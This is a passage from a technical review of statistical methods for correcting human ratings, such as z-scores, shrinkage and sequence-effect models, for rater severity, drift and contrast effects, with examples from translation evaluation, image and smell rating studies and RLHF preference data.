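| Rank | Place in the session, counted from the lowest | 1, 2, 3 |

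Subtracting the session mean corrects only for how harshly or leniently a participant rates. Z-scores also correct for spread, so a participant who gives 2, 4, 6 and one who gives 3, 4, 5 get the same normalized scores. Ranks discard the size of the gaps, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 7 become identical.

Min-max scaling depends heavily on the lowest and highest scores in a session. In a session with scores of 4, 5, 6 and 7, the 5 becomes 0.33, but if the participant also gives one response a 1, the 5 becomes 0.67. *SSA-COMET* (2025), a project on translation for African languages, reduces this problem by first calculating z-scores for each evaluator. It then sets the ends of the scale at the averages of the 800 highest and 800 lowest z-scores in the whole dataset.

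Some researchers convert z-scores back to a familiar scale. *AIGCIQA2023* (2023), a database of ratings of AI-generated images, uses the formula 100(*z* + 3)/6, so each participant's average rating becomes 50. The result looks like an ordinary score out of 100, but a participant who rated only excellent images would still average 50.

### The assumption that sessions are alike

Suppose one participant scores three responses 5, 6 and 7, and another scores three different responses 1, 2 and 3. If a developer assigned the responses at random and each session had many more of them, the two sets would probably have similar average quality. Most of the four-point difference in average score would then come from one participant rating more severely, and normalization would correctly remove it.

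If the first session contained better responses, normalization erases a real difference. It can also create false preferences between responses from different sessions. After subtracting each session's mean, the response that scored 3 has a value of 1 and the response that scored 5 has a value of −1, so the weaker response ranks higher.

Scores alone cannot show whether a session's low scores come from a harsh rater or from poor responses. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021), a study of an annual machine translation competition, illustrates this with sets of four sentences. A raw score of 50 becomes a z-score of 0 when the session's scores are 25, 50, 50 and 75, but 0.39 when they are 0, 25, 50 and 75, and −0.39 when they are 25, 50, 75 and 100. The set that includes a 0 could come from a harsh annotator or from a batch that happened to contain a very bad translation.

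If participants judge each response against the others in the session, as range-frequency theory predicts, normalization can make the resulting shift in ratings worse. In the earlier example, a response of quality 50 got a 4.9 in a session of mostly weaker responses, where the average rating was 3.6, and a 3.1 in a session of mostly stronger ones, where the average was 4.4. Subtracting each session's average gives 1.3 and −1.3, so the gap between the two ratings grows from 1.8 points to about 2.6. In the stronger session, participants had already rated the response lower because the others were strong, and normalization lowered its score again.

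Knowles tested how much the mix matters in real evaluations by recalculating 46 rankings of translation systems from 2018 to 2020 without the scores of human translations, which annotators had rated alongside the systems. Removing those scores did not affect the systems' raw averages, so any changes in their order came from the normalization. The order changed in 18 of 25 rankings where annotators had rated sentences within documents, but in only 4 of 21 where they had rated sentences in isolation.

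The difference comes from how the organizers filled the batches. With isolated sentences, nearly every batch contained translations from every system. Documents took up more space, so each batch covered fewer systems. In the English–Lithuanian evaluation of 2019, each system appeared in 38 to 51 batches, but any two systems appeared together in only 17 to 31.

Many of the changes were small, such as two similar systems trading places, but one was more serious. Knowles divided the scores of human translations in the 2020 English–German evaluation by various amounts to simulate weaker competitors. When she divided them by 1.5, the system AFRL ranked in a higher significance group than PROMT_NMT. When she divided them by 2, PROMT_NMT ranked significantly higher than AFRL, although neither system's raw scores had changed.

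Balancing the chatbots across sessions therefore matters even more when an analyst plans to normalize. Developers should balance the prompts too. Knowles found that some documents were hard for most translation systems, so a participant whose session contains many difficult prompts could look like a severe rater.

### Why normalization cannot repair a reversed pair

All four methods keep the order of scores within a session, so if contrast, anchoring on early items, or drift has reversed a pair, they cannot restore the correct order. In the earlier example, response A deserved 62 points and response B 55, but contrast changed their scores to 53 and 58. If the session has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, their z-scores are 0.15 and 0.40, and B still scores higher.

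A developer who forms pairs only within sessions and records only the winner will get the same pairs with or without normalization. Normalization matters for pairs of responses from different sessions, for reward models that predict individual scores, and for training that uses preference strength.

Normalizing by prompt can be more useful than normalizing by session. *ELQA* (2022), a collection of questions and answers about English, had raters score five answers to each question from 1 to 5. The paper warns that z-scores over all of a rater's scores don't account for which answers belong to the same question. Subtracting the average score of the five answers would remove the effects of both the question's difficulty and the rater's severity. The resulting scores couldn't be used to compare answers to different questions, but preference pairs don't require that comparison. *Z-Reward* (2026),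 a reward model for generated images, is similarly trained using the gaps between scores for images made from the same prompt, after annotators have scored them against a shared rubric.

An analyst could address drift by splitting a session into blocks and normalizing each block separately. This can change the order of scores from different blocks, so it could correct the order of two responses that drift had reversed. It could also reverse two responses that were in the right order, because it assumes that the blocks are equal in quality.

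Suppose a participant becomes 10 points harsher over 60 responses in random order. With four blocks of 15, the average shift between neighbouring blocks is 2.5 points, and between the first and last blocks it is 7.5. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 apart from the drift, the difference between two block means has a random error of

$$20\sqrt{\frac{2}{15}} \approx 7.3 \text{ points}$$

Block normalization would therefore add about as much error as it removed when comparing the first and last blocks, and much more than it removed when comparing neighbouring blocks. It makes sense only when drift is large or the developer has balanced the quality of the blocks in advance.

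A similar problem occurs on a larger scale in translation evaluations, because WMT has sometimes normalized each batch of 100 to 200 sentences separately. Two sentences with the same raw score can then get different z-scores if they are in different batches. Knowles and Lo compared annotators' raw scores with these batch-level z-scores and found that the rank correlation was above 0.9 in most cases but fell to 0.76 in the most extreme ones. Some of the changes may have corrected real drift, but these data aren't enough to distinguish drift from differences in quality between batches.

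### Noise in short sessions

Even when sessions are alike on average, a few scores give only a rough estimate of a participant's severity. With six scores and a standard deviation of 1.5, the session mean has a standard error of

$$\frac{1.5}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 0.61$$

Subtracting the mean adds this error to every score in the session. If participants' severity varies by less than 0.61 points, normalization adds more error than it removes. Z-scores also need an estimate of the standard deviation, which is typically off by about 31% with six scores that follow a bell curve. A true standard deviation of 1.5 could easily be estimated as 1.0 or 2.0. Subtracting the mean is therefore safer than z-scores in very short sessions.

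Experience in peer review, where each reviewer rates only a few papers, also suggests caution. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) quotes John Langford, programme chair of a 2012 machine learning conference, who found reviewer normalization "significantly harmful". The paper explains that corrections can fail because people's scales differ in complicated ways and because there are too few scores to estimate them.

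Some researchers set a minimum number of ratings. *A Comparison of Approaches to Document-level Machine Translation* (2021) excluded raters who had scored fewer than 10 translations on a 100-point scale. But if a rater's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the mean of 10 scores still has a standard error of 6.3 points.

The usual answer is shrinkage, which subtracts only part of the difference between a session's mean and the mean of all sessions:

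$$s' = s - k\,(\bar{s} - \bar{S}), \qquad k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + d^2/n}$$

Here $\bar{S}$ is the mean across all sessions, *τ* is the standard deviation of severity between sessions and *n* is the number of scores in the session. The fraction *k* is close to 0 when the session mean is mostly noise and close to 1 when it is a reliable guide to severity. The table shows the typical error that remains in a session's scores when *d* is 1.5 and *τ* is 0.5:

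| Scores in the session | No normalization | Full subtraction | Shrinkage | Value of *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 15 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| 60 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.87 |

If a session of six scores averages 5 and the overall mean is 4, shrinkage subtracts 0.4 from each score instead of a full point. In a session of 60 scores, shrinkage subtracts nearly the whole difference between the two means.

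An analyst can estimate *τ* from how much the session means vary. With six scores per session, chance alone gives the means a variance of 1.5²/6, or 0.375. If their observed variance is 0.625, the remaining 0.25 implies a *τ* of 0.5. But an analyst who does this is attributing all the extra variation to severity. If some sessions contained better responses, shrinkage would still erase part of the real difference in quality.

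*No Language Left Behind* used its shared calibration items to test similar partial corrections, either multiplying the adjustment by a constant or reducing the most extreme adjustments. Every version agreed better with automatic metrics than the uncorrected scores did, and the versions differed little. The calibration sets were large, so noise in the means was probably a minor problem.

Combining several sessions from the same participant also reduces noise. In *QoNext* (2025), more than 70 people rated answers on a scale of 1 to 5. Each session had 54 randomized question-answer pairs, and each person completed up to four sessions. The researchers calculated z-scores from all of a person's ratings together, then rescaled them to run from 1 to 5. The standard error of a person's mean rating is about 14% of the standard deviation with one session and 7% with four. However, if a person rated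 more harshly on one day than another, that difference stays in the scores.

*Quality Assessment of Low Light Restored Images* (2022) normalized each person's scores separately for each session, using that session's mean and standard deviation. The sessions took place a day apart. This method removes daily changes in how severely a person rates, but it estimates each mean and standard deviation from fewer ratings. The better choice depends on whether a person's severity changes more from day to day than a session mean varies by chance, and neither study tested this.

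### Tests on translations

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) ran the strongest test of normalization on AI output in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings of sentences or short passages machine-translated from English into German or Chinese. Professional translators marked the errors, and a formula scored each translation by the number and seriousness of its errors.

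Three translators rated each output, so the researchers could simulate many smaller evaluations by selecting different ratings. They then measured how often two simulated evaluations agreed, counting a pair as stable only if every significant difference between systems in the first had the same direction in the second.

They compared raw scores with three kinds of normalization. One multiplied each translator's scores to give everyone the same mean, another also gave more weight to translators who found more errors, and the third used z-scores. Z-scores gave the most stable rankings, but the benefit depended on the design:

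- When the same translator rated every system's output for a document, and all translators did equal shares of the work, the gain was modest. For German it was very small in the larger evaluations.
- When a few translators did most of the work, z-scores helped much more. For German, though, the rankings remained less stable than those from raw scores with equal workloads.
- When different translators could rate the outputs for the same document, z-scores again helped considerably. For Chinese, they could make the rankings as stable as those from the better design.

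Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only weakly, because z-scores mostly help by correcting for study designs they advise against. A translator's severity already cancels out of a preference pair when the same translator rates all the outputs being compared. Having one translator rate all the outputs for a document roughly doubled stability for German compared with unrestricted assignment. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) adopted their z-scores for its own ratings of translation errors.

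Stable rankings can still be wrong. A method that hid real differences could look stable, because an evaluation that finds no significant differences has no findings to contradict. Riley and colleagues reduce this concern by trying about a dozen other measures, all of which led to the same conclusions. They still warn that making rankings less variable could make them less accurate.

The translators also gave far more scores than most chatbot raters do. An evaluation that used every German document once would have about 2,800 scores per translator. A mean of that many scores would be much more precise than the mean of a session of 15 or 60 chatbot responses, so the results probably overstate how much normalizing helps in short sessions.

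*QoNext* is closer to a chatbot session but reports no comparison of normalized and raw scores. *AGHI-QA* (2025), in which 23 people each rated AI-generated images of humans over ten sessions, also used z-scores. Each session had a random selection of images, which makes the assumption of equal quality more reasonable. Both studies show that normalization is common practice, but not how much it helps.

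### Whether scores carry more than ranks

Converting a participant's scores to z-scores changes their mean and spread but not the shape of their distribution. If one person gives mostly 1s and 5s and another gives mostly 3s, their z-scores will still be distributed differently. Knowles and Lo suggest using the median and interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores) as an alternative, which extreme scores affect less. This method doesn't change the shape either.

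*ReasonEdit* (2026), which collected ratings of written critiques of image edits, converted each annotator's scores to percentiles because the scores ran only from 1 to 5 and did not follow a bell curve. Suppose an annotator gives 40% of critiques a score below 4, 40% a 4 and 20% a 5. A 4 then covers the 40th to 80th percentiles, so it is assigned the midpoint, the 60th, and a 5 is assigned the 90th. The researchers averaged the percentiles across annotators, converted the averages to positions on a bell curve, and trained a reward model on the results.

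Converting scores to percentiles doesn't assume that the steps between scores are equal, but it still assumes that annotators rated critiques of similar quality. It also discards how high the original scores were, so an annotator who gives ten critiques a 5 and another who gives ten a 2 would produce identical percentiles.

Wang and Shah prove that the original scores can be useful even if everyone uses a different scale. In their simplest case, two people each score a different one of two items, assigned at random. Each person's scale can be any function that gives better items higher scores. Each person has only one score, so ranking within each person's scores is useless, and subtracting each person's mean turns both scores into 0.

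Suppose response A is worth 4 and response B is worth 2. The severe participant reports these values accurately, while the lenient one adds 3. If the severe participant rates A and the lenient one rates B, A scores 4 and B scores 5. If they swap, A scores 7 and B scores 2. When both assignments are equally likely, choosing the response with the higher score is right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

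Wang and Shah's method chooses the higher-scoring item with a probability that grows with the gap *g* between the scores. One version is

$$P(\text{choose the higher score}) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{g}{1+g}\right)$$

When B scores higher, the gap is 1, so the method chooses B 75% of the time and correctly chooses A the other 25%. When A scores higher, the gap is 5 and the method chooses A about 92% of the time. On average, it is right about 58% of the time.

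The method works because both participants would score A above B if they rated both. A's lead when the lenient participant rates it is therefore larger than its deficit when the severe participant rates it. This holds for any pair of increasing scales, so the method always beats guessing. Wang and Shah also prove that no deterministic rule can guarantee this.

The guarantee makes the randomized method less accurate than choosing the higher score when participants score accurately. If both participants were accurate, A and B would get 4 and 2, and choosing the higher score would always be right, but the randomized method would choose A only 83% of the time. In a simulation where one of two reviewers added a constant to every score, the randomized method made about 9% fewer errors than guessing, so it was still wrong about 45% of the time.

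The proof supports keeping the original scores and assigning responses at random, but it is less useful for making preference pairs. Wang and Shah exclude quick crowdsourcing tasks, where people's scores may not match how they would rank the same items. Their main model also assumes that each person uses a fixed scale, so the guarantee does not cover contrast or other shifts that favour a particular response.

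## Estimating the effects and subtracting them

Normalization applies the same rule to every score in a session, so it cannot correct a shift that affects some responses more than others. An analyst who knows the order of the responses can try to estimate the shift in each score separately and subtract it. This requires a model with a term for each cause of the shift, and data in which those causes vary independently.

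### One equation for a score

Let $s_t$ be the score that a participant gives to the response at position *t*. A model that covers all four explanations is

$$s_t = q_t + a + m_t + d_t + c\,(q_{t-1} - \bar{q}) + k\,(s_{t-1} - \bar{s}) + e_t$$

where $\bar{q}$ and $\bar{s}$ are the average quality and the average score. The terms are:

- $q_t$, the quality of the response, which is what the developer wants to know.
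- *a*, the participant's severity, which is negative for a harsh participant.
- $m_t$, the effect of the session's mix. It differs between responses in the same session, because it depends on how many of the others are worse.
- $d_t$, the effect of position, which includes drift and practice.
- *c*, the effect of the previous response's quality, which is negative under contrast.
- *k*, the effect of the previous score, which is positive under assimilation.
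- $e_t$, random noise.

Suppose a response is worth 60 points, and the average quality and average score are both 50. The participant is harsh (−5), most of the other responses are weak (+3), and scores have drifted down during the session (−2). The previous response was worth 80 and received 74. If *c* is −0.1 and *k* is 0.1, contrast lowers the score by 3 points and assimilation raises it by 2.4. The expected score is 55.4, so an analyst who knew every term would add back 4.6 points.

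The equation leaves out some effects found in earlier experiments. Participants are cautious at the start of a session, so they score good responses lower and poor ones higher, and no single value of $d_1$ fits both. A model needs a multiplier that compresses early scores towards the middle. It also needs a term for the lasting influence of the opening responses, such as the average quality of the first five.

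### Which design separates which effects

A participant who rates 60 responses supplies 60 scores, but the model has 60 unknown qualities to estimate, plus the shifts caused by context. Several participants therefore have to rate the same responses, and they have to see them in different orders. Suppose a response always follows an excellent one and averages 52 points. Its quality could be 52 with no contrast effect or 55 with a contrast effect of −3, and more ratings in the same order wouldn't show which.

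| Design | What an analyst can estimate | What stays mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Same responses, one shared order | Differences in severity | Quality, mix, position and previous response |
| Same responses, separate random orders | Average effects of position and of the previous response | Quality and mix |
| Different but overlapping sets of responses, assigned at random | The effect of the mix as well | Personal taste and noise |
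| Repeats early and late in a session | One participant's drift and noise | Drift and familiarity with the response |

Giving each participant a separate order also helps to distinguish anchoring on early items from the effect of the mix of strong and weak responses. If everyone rates the same 60 responses, the mix is the same for all of them, but some participants happen to start with strong responses and others with weak ones. A lasting difference between their later scores would then suggest anchoring on the early items.

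The two carry-over effects are the hardest to separate. Random order determines which response comes before another, but the participant chooses the previous score. A better previous response therefore changes the next score by about *c* + *k* per point. This sum can be zero even when both effects are real, as the ratings of faces showed. An analyst can try to separate the effects with the lagged regression described earlier, but slow changes in severity produce the same coefficients. The regression also needs a measure of the previous response's quality other than this participant's score, which isn't available when each response has only one rating.

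A correction does not always require knowing the cause. If a participant has just scored a response 10 points above its usual rating, and the next score tends to be 2 points too high, the analyst should subtract 2 points whether the reason is assimilation or a lenient spell. The cause matters more for prevention, since hiding the previous score could reduce assimilation but would not prevent changes in severity.

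Repeated items show how one participant's ratings change, but the two ratings differ in more than their position. In *IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset of teenagers' communication annotated for manipulation and persuasion, each annotator labelled 30 texts, then 174 or 175 others, and then the same 30 again without access to the earlier labels. A change between the two rounds could come from drift, from having read the text before, or from knowing what the other texts were like.

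Adding two groups of participants would remove some of this ambiguity. Suppose one group rates a response early and averages 60, while another rates it only late and averages 56. Drift and other position effects then lower the score by 4 points. If a third group rates it both early and late, and its average falls from 60 to 58, the second reading has raised the late score by 2 points, from 56 to 58.

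Random order can protect some conclusions even when nobody estimates the drift. Zamaraeva and colleagues point out that drift in their annoyance labels affects every kind of sentence alike if the sentences are shuffled, so comparisons between kinds are safer than absolute rates. They also checked whether one of their main comparisons differed between the first and second batches, and found no significant change for either annotator.

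Even when texts are rated in random order, context can affect a comparison of two people's scores for a single text. The annotators of the Estonian subjectivity dataset each had their own order, and Gailit and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the disagreement between them. An analyst can't tell from two scores for one text whether they differ because of opinion or context, and so has to estimate the context effect from all the texts together before subtracting it from either score.

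Most preference datasets would not support even the simplest version of the model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to audit such data for shifts caused by raters' stress, though they have not yet tested it. They note that datasets often include timestamps, less reliably include rater identifiers, and usually lack records of time on task and of what a rater had already seen. An analyst with both timestamps and identifiers could reconstruct much of the order in which each rater saw the responses, but timestamps alone are not enough to tell which response a rater had read just before.

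### A test on smells

Mignemi and colleagues' model is the closest existing one to the equation above. It has terms for quality, severity and the previous item's quality, and a multiplier for how sharply participants separate good items from poor ones, which can change as they go on. It has no terms for the previous score or the mix.

The method was applied to ratings of smells that people had made at home. Each person smelled ten odours and rated them on several scales, and the analysis used the ratings of pleasantness, warmth, familiarity and edibility. Each set of ten came in four orders, and two of the odours appeared in every set. The analysis covers 100 randomly chosen people and 58 odours. Because only those two odours linked the sets, the data provided little information about how the mix of odours in a set affected ratings of the other 56, even with a term for that effect in the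 model.

Adding the sequence effects improved the model only slightly. Mignemi and colleagues compared models by WAIC, an estimate of how well a model would predict new data, where lower is better:

| Model | WAIC |
|---|---|
| Older model without sequence effects | 11,158.7 |
| Extended model without sequence effects | 9,659.8 |
| Extended model with sequence effects | 9,646.0 |
| The same, with a different assumption about how odour quality varies | 9,667.6 |

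Nearly all of the improvement came from other features of the extended model, such as allowing for a person being unusually harsh on a particular odour. The gain of 13.8 from the sequence effects is smaller than the difference made by a technical assumption. Under that assumption, the model with sequence effects did worse than the extended model without them.

The estimates for individual people were too uncertain to use for correction. Some suggested a very strong effect of the previous odour, but their 95% intervals included zero. This is expected, because a person who rates ten odours provides only nine transitions from one odour to the next. An analyst with short sessions should probably estimate one average effect for everyone and let each person's estimate differ from it only as far as their data justify, as shrinkage does for severity.

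The change in discrimination was clearer. The multiplier rose from about 0.86 at the first odour to about 1.10 around the eighth or ninth, then fell to about 1.05 at the tenth. A person who favoured the higher of two neighbouring scores by odds of 3 to 1 at a multiplier of 1 would favour it by about 2.6 to 1 at the start and 3.3 to 1 at the peak. Mignemi and colleagues interpret this as practice. The multiplier could also rise in a similar way if people were cautious about using the ends of the scale early on, and the model does not distinguish these explanations.

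### Learning the correction from known answers

In *Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies*, Mozer, Pashler and colleagues (2010) tested whether subtracting sequence effects brings judgments closer to the truth. They chose length estimation because every length has a correct answer, and collected ratings in two experiments. They assumed that each rating came from a hidden sensation and tried to recover the sensations from the ratings.

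They used a conditional random field, a statistical model that estimates a whole sequence of hidden values together instead of one at a time. They constrained it with psychological theories of how people judge things relative to recent experience. The correction reduced the error in people's judgments by more than 20%.

The benefit depends on how error is measured. A 20% drop in the typical size of an error is equivalent to averaging 1.56 independent ratings instead of using one, while a 20% drop in the average squared error is equivalent to averaging 1.25. Either gain would be worth having when ratings are expensive. But a model that learns from true lengths can also fix errors unrelated to order, such as a habit of overestimating short lines. The gain can be credited to sequence effects only if it is measured against scores already corrected for such habits.

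Developers rarely have true answers for chatbot responses. In 2011, Mozer, Benjamin Link and Pashler published an unsupervised version that doesn't need true answers. It estimates people's impressions and the influence of their recent judgments at the same time. They tested it on judgments of the gap between two dots, the appeal of films judged from an advertisement, and the morality of actions, and reported that its estimates matched people's impressions more closely than the raw ratings did.

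Such a method alternates between estimating the quality of each response and estimating the context effects. An analyst could start with each response's average score as a rough measure of its quality, and use it to estimate how much the previous response and its score shift the next score. Subtracting these shifts gives better estimates of quality, which give better estimates of the shifts, and the analyst repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. This works only if participants see the responses in different orders. If they all see the same order, the average scores already include the shifts, and repeating the steps cannot separate the shifts from quality.

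Films and moral judgments are more like chatbot responses than lengths are, but they have no true score. Any gain from subtracting the effects therefore has to be measured another way, such as by better predictions of ratings the analyst held back.

### Correcting by insertion

Wang and Pananjady take a different approach that needs only one participant's scores and their order. Under their rule, an item's score is *r*/(*t* + 1), where *r* is its rank among the items rated so far and *t* is its position. For each score in turn, the procedure finds the rank whose score under this rule is closest to the one given, and inserts the item at that rank in a growing list.

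Take five responses, A to E, whose true order from worst to best is A, E, B, C, D. The participant reads them in alphabetical order and gives slightly noisy scores:

| Response | Score | Possible scores without noise | Nearest | List so far, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 1/2 | 1/2 | A |
| B | 0.62 | 1/3, 2/3 | 2/3 | A, B |
| C | 0.78 | 1/4, 2/4, 3/4 | 3/4 | A, B, C |
| D | 0.77 | 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5 | 4/5 | A, B, C, D |
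| E | 0.38 | 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6, 5/6 | 2/6 | A, E, B, C, D |

Two pairs are in the wrong order in the raw scores. E is below A because it followed three strong responses, and D is just below C because of noise. The procedure corrects both errors. E's score of 0.38 is closest to 2/6, which corresponds to second-lowest of five, so E goes above A.

The procedure can reverse a correct ranking when a participant has an outside standard. Suppose such a participant accurately rates the first response 0.9 and the second 0.6. Because 0.6 is closer to 2/3 than to 1/3, the procedure ranks the second response higher.

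To prevent this, the analyst can start the list with a blank entry for each item they assume the participant has seen before, and remove these entries at the end. With five blank entries, the first response's possible scores are sevenths, and 0.9 is nearest to 6/7, which places it above all five. The second response's possible scores are eighths, and 0.6 is nearest to 5/8, which places it above only four entries and so below the first response. The more prior items the analyst assumes, the closer the result gets to the raw ranking.

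### What the proofs guarantee

All the guarantees assume that participants score by the formula. If they also score without noise, the procedure always recovers the correct ranking. Raw scores can fail even then, because any session of eight or more items has some presentation order for which they rank a substantial share of the pairs the wrong way round.

When scores are noisy, the guarantee limits how far items end up from their true ranks on average. If the order is random and no score is off by more than *δ* on the scale from 0 to 1, the average distance, as a share of the session's length, is at most a fixed multiple of *δ*. Wang and Pananjady also prove that in a long session no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. They do not give the sizes of these constants, so a developer cannot use the result to calculate how many places off to expect items to be.

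Another guarantee is that the expected error at each position is at most a constant multiple of *δ* log *n*, where *n* is the number of items, so no part of the session has very large errors when noise is low. The raw ranking has no such guarantee because its first item always gets a score near 1/2. Even in a long session with hardly any noise, that item would be misplaced by about a quarter of the session's length on average, or 25 places out of 100.

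### Simulated and real scores

In simulations, the procedure ranked items better than the raw scores did. Wang and Pananjady generated scores from their formula, added noise and averaged over 1,000 runs for each setting. The advantage was largest for early items and when noise was low. The largest remaining error was at about the sixth position instead of the first. But the simulated participants followed exactly the rule that the procedure assumes, so the simulations tested it under ideal conditions.

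The scores from the circle experiments are a harder test:

| Experiment | Raw ranking | Insertion procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Five circles in all 120 orders | Accurate overall | Overcorrected, most of all with few assumed prior items |
| Five small or large circles, then five large ones | Less accurate than insertion with 5 or 10 prior items | High error with no prior items, lower error with 5 or 10 |
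| Two orders chosen to test for a reversal | Less accurate than insertion | Better with various numbers of prior items, but overcorrected with none |

In the first experiment, which is the most relevant to a developer who randomizes the order, the raw scores did as well as the corrected scores or better. The correction helped in the other two, where Wang and Pananjady had chosen sequences likely to mislead participants. They also knew the true sizes of the circles, so they could see which number of prior items worked best, whereas a developer has to choose this number without that check.

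One suggestion is to measure the size of the effect in an experiment with a known order. Another is to choose the value that makes two people's corrected rankings most alike when both saw the same sequence. But people who see the same sequence share the same shifts, so their raw rankings can agree closely and still be wrong. Comparing people who saw the same responses in different orders would be more informative, because a good correction should bring their rankings closer together.

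Wang and Pananjady recommend using the procedure to supplement the scores, not replace them. In hiring, for example, an employer could look more closely at a candidate when the corrected and raw rankings conflict. Similarly, a developer could send a pair of responses to another participant when the correction reverses their order. If the correction was wrong, the only downside is an extra rating.

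### When subtracting adds error

A correction helps only if it is close enough to the real shift. If a score is 3 points too low, adding anything between 0 and 6 points brings it closer to its true value, while adding 8 points or subtracting 1 makes it worse. An analyst who estimates the right size but the wrong sign for the carry-over effect will double the error.

Correction also has a limited benefit when the order is random. In the ratings of photographs described earlier, order accounted for about 5% of the variance of a rating, so a perfect correction would improve the precision of an average as much as collecting 5% more ratings. For ellipses, where order accounted for 20%, it would improve precision as much as collecting 25% more. Real corrections would achieve less, and when order accounts for only 5% of the variance, it may be easier to collect the extra ratings.

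Correction would help far more when all participants rate the responses in the same order, but the model then cannot separate the shift caused by the order from the quality of the responses. One solution is to have a small group of participants rate the same responses, each in a separate random order, then estimate the effects from their scores and use the estimates to correct the other participants' scores. This assumes that both groups react to the order in the same way.

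### Checking a correction without true answers

Corrected ratings of a poem can't be checked against a correct score, as judgments of length can, because nobody can look up how much a person should like a poem. The analyst can still test the correction by checking its predictions. Hidden repeats work well for this, as long as the analyst leaves the second ratings out when fitting the model.

Suppose a participant rates a response 66 right after a poor one, and the model estimates that this order raised the score by 4 points. The corrected score is 62. The hidden repeat follows an excellent response, which the model estimates will lower the score by 3 points, so the model predicts 59. If the participant gives 60, the prediction is off by 1 point, while the first rating alone would have been off by 6. The repeat has to follow a different response than the original did, because otherwise the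 same shift would recur.

This test can make a bad model look good. An unusually high rating is often partly luck, so any method that moves scores towards the average will predict repeats better than the raw ratings do. The fair comparison is with a model that has the same terms for quality and severity but none for order. If order accounts for 5% of the variance, the test also needs about 300 repeats for the gain from even a perfect correction to reach twice its standard error. A hundred participants with four repeats each would be enough, but one participant could not supply 300 in a session.

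An analyst can also shuffle the recorded order within each session and refit the model. The shuffled order is meaningless, so if the model still shows carry-over effects or predicts repeats better, those results come from something other than order.

### Shifts and changes of mind

Even a correction that predicts well may remove information the developer should keep. If a participant learns from a thorough answer to look for a safety warning, they will give lower scores to later answers without one. The correction would treat these lower scores as contrast or drift and raise them, even though they reflect a better-informed judgment.

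There may also be no fixed opinion to recover. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a spectrum of annotator responses, from non-attitudes, which contain no real opinion, to genuine preferences. They argue that people often construct a preference on the spot from available cues. On this view, the participant had no pre-existing $q_t$ for the session to distort.

A developer can answer this by defining quality as the average score a response would get across all orders and mixes of interest. That average exists even if people form their opinions while rating, and randomization with unlimited participants would measure it. But the definition doesn't settle whether the average is the right target. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe preference data as an average over the states that raters were in when they judged. If 80% of fresh raters prefer response A but only 40% of tired ones do, and each state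 supplies half the judgments, A wins 60% of the time. The best-fitting gap in reward is then 0.41, compared with 1.39 for fresh raters alone. Few developers would object to using only the fresh raters' judgments in this case. But if the later raters were better informed instead of tired, using only the early judgments would discard the better half of the data.

How long a shift lasts can help the developer decide whether to subtract it. A contrast effect from the previous response should fade within a few items, while a new standard should persist and show up mainly in responses that have the fault in question. Subtracting short-lived carry-over effects is therefore safer than subtracting lasting changes. For lasting changes, the developer can show participants an early response again at the end, with the score they gave it, and ask whether they would change it. A participant who lowers the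 score and points to the missing warning has probably changed their mind, and the developer should then revise the early scores instead of the late ones.
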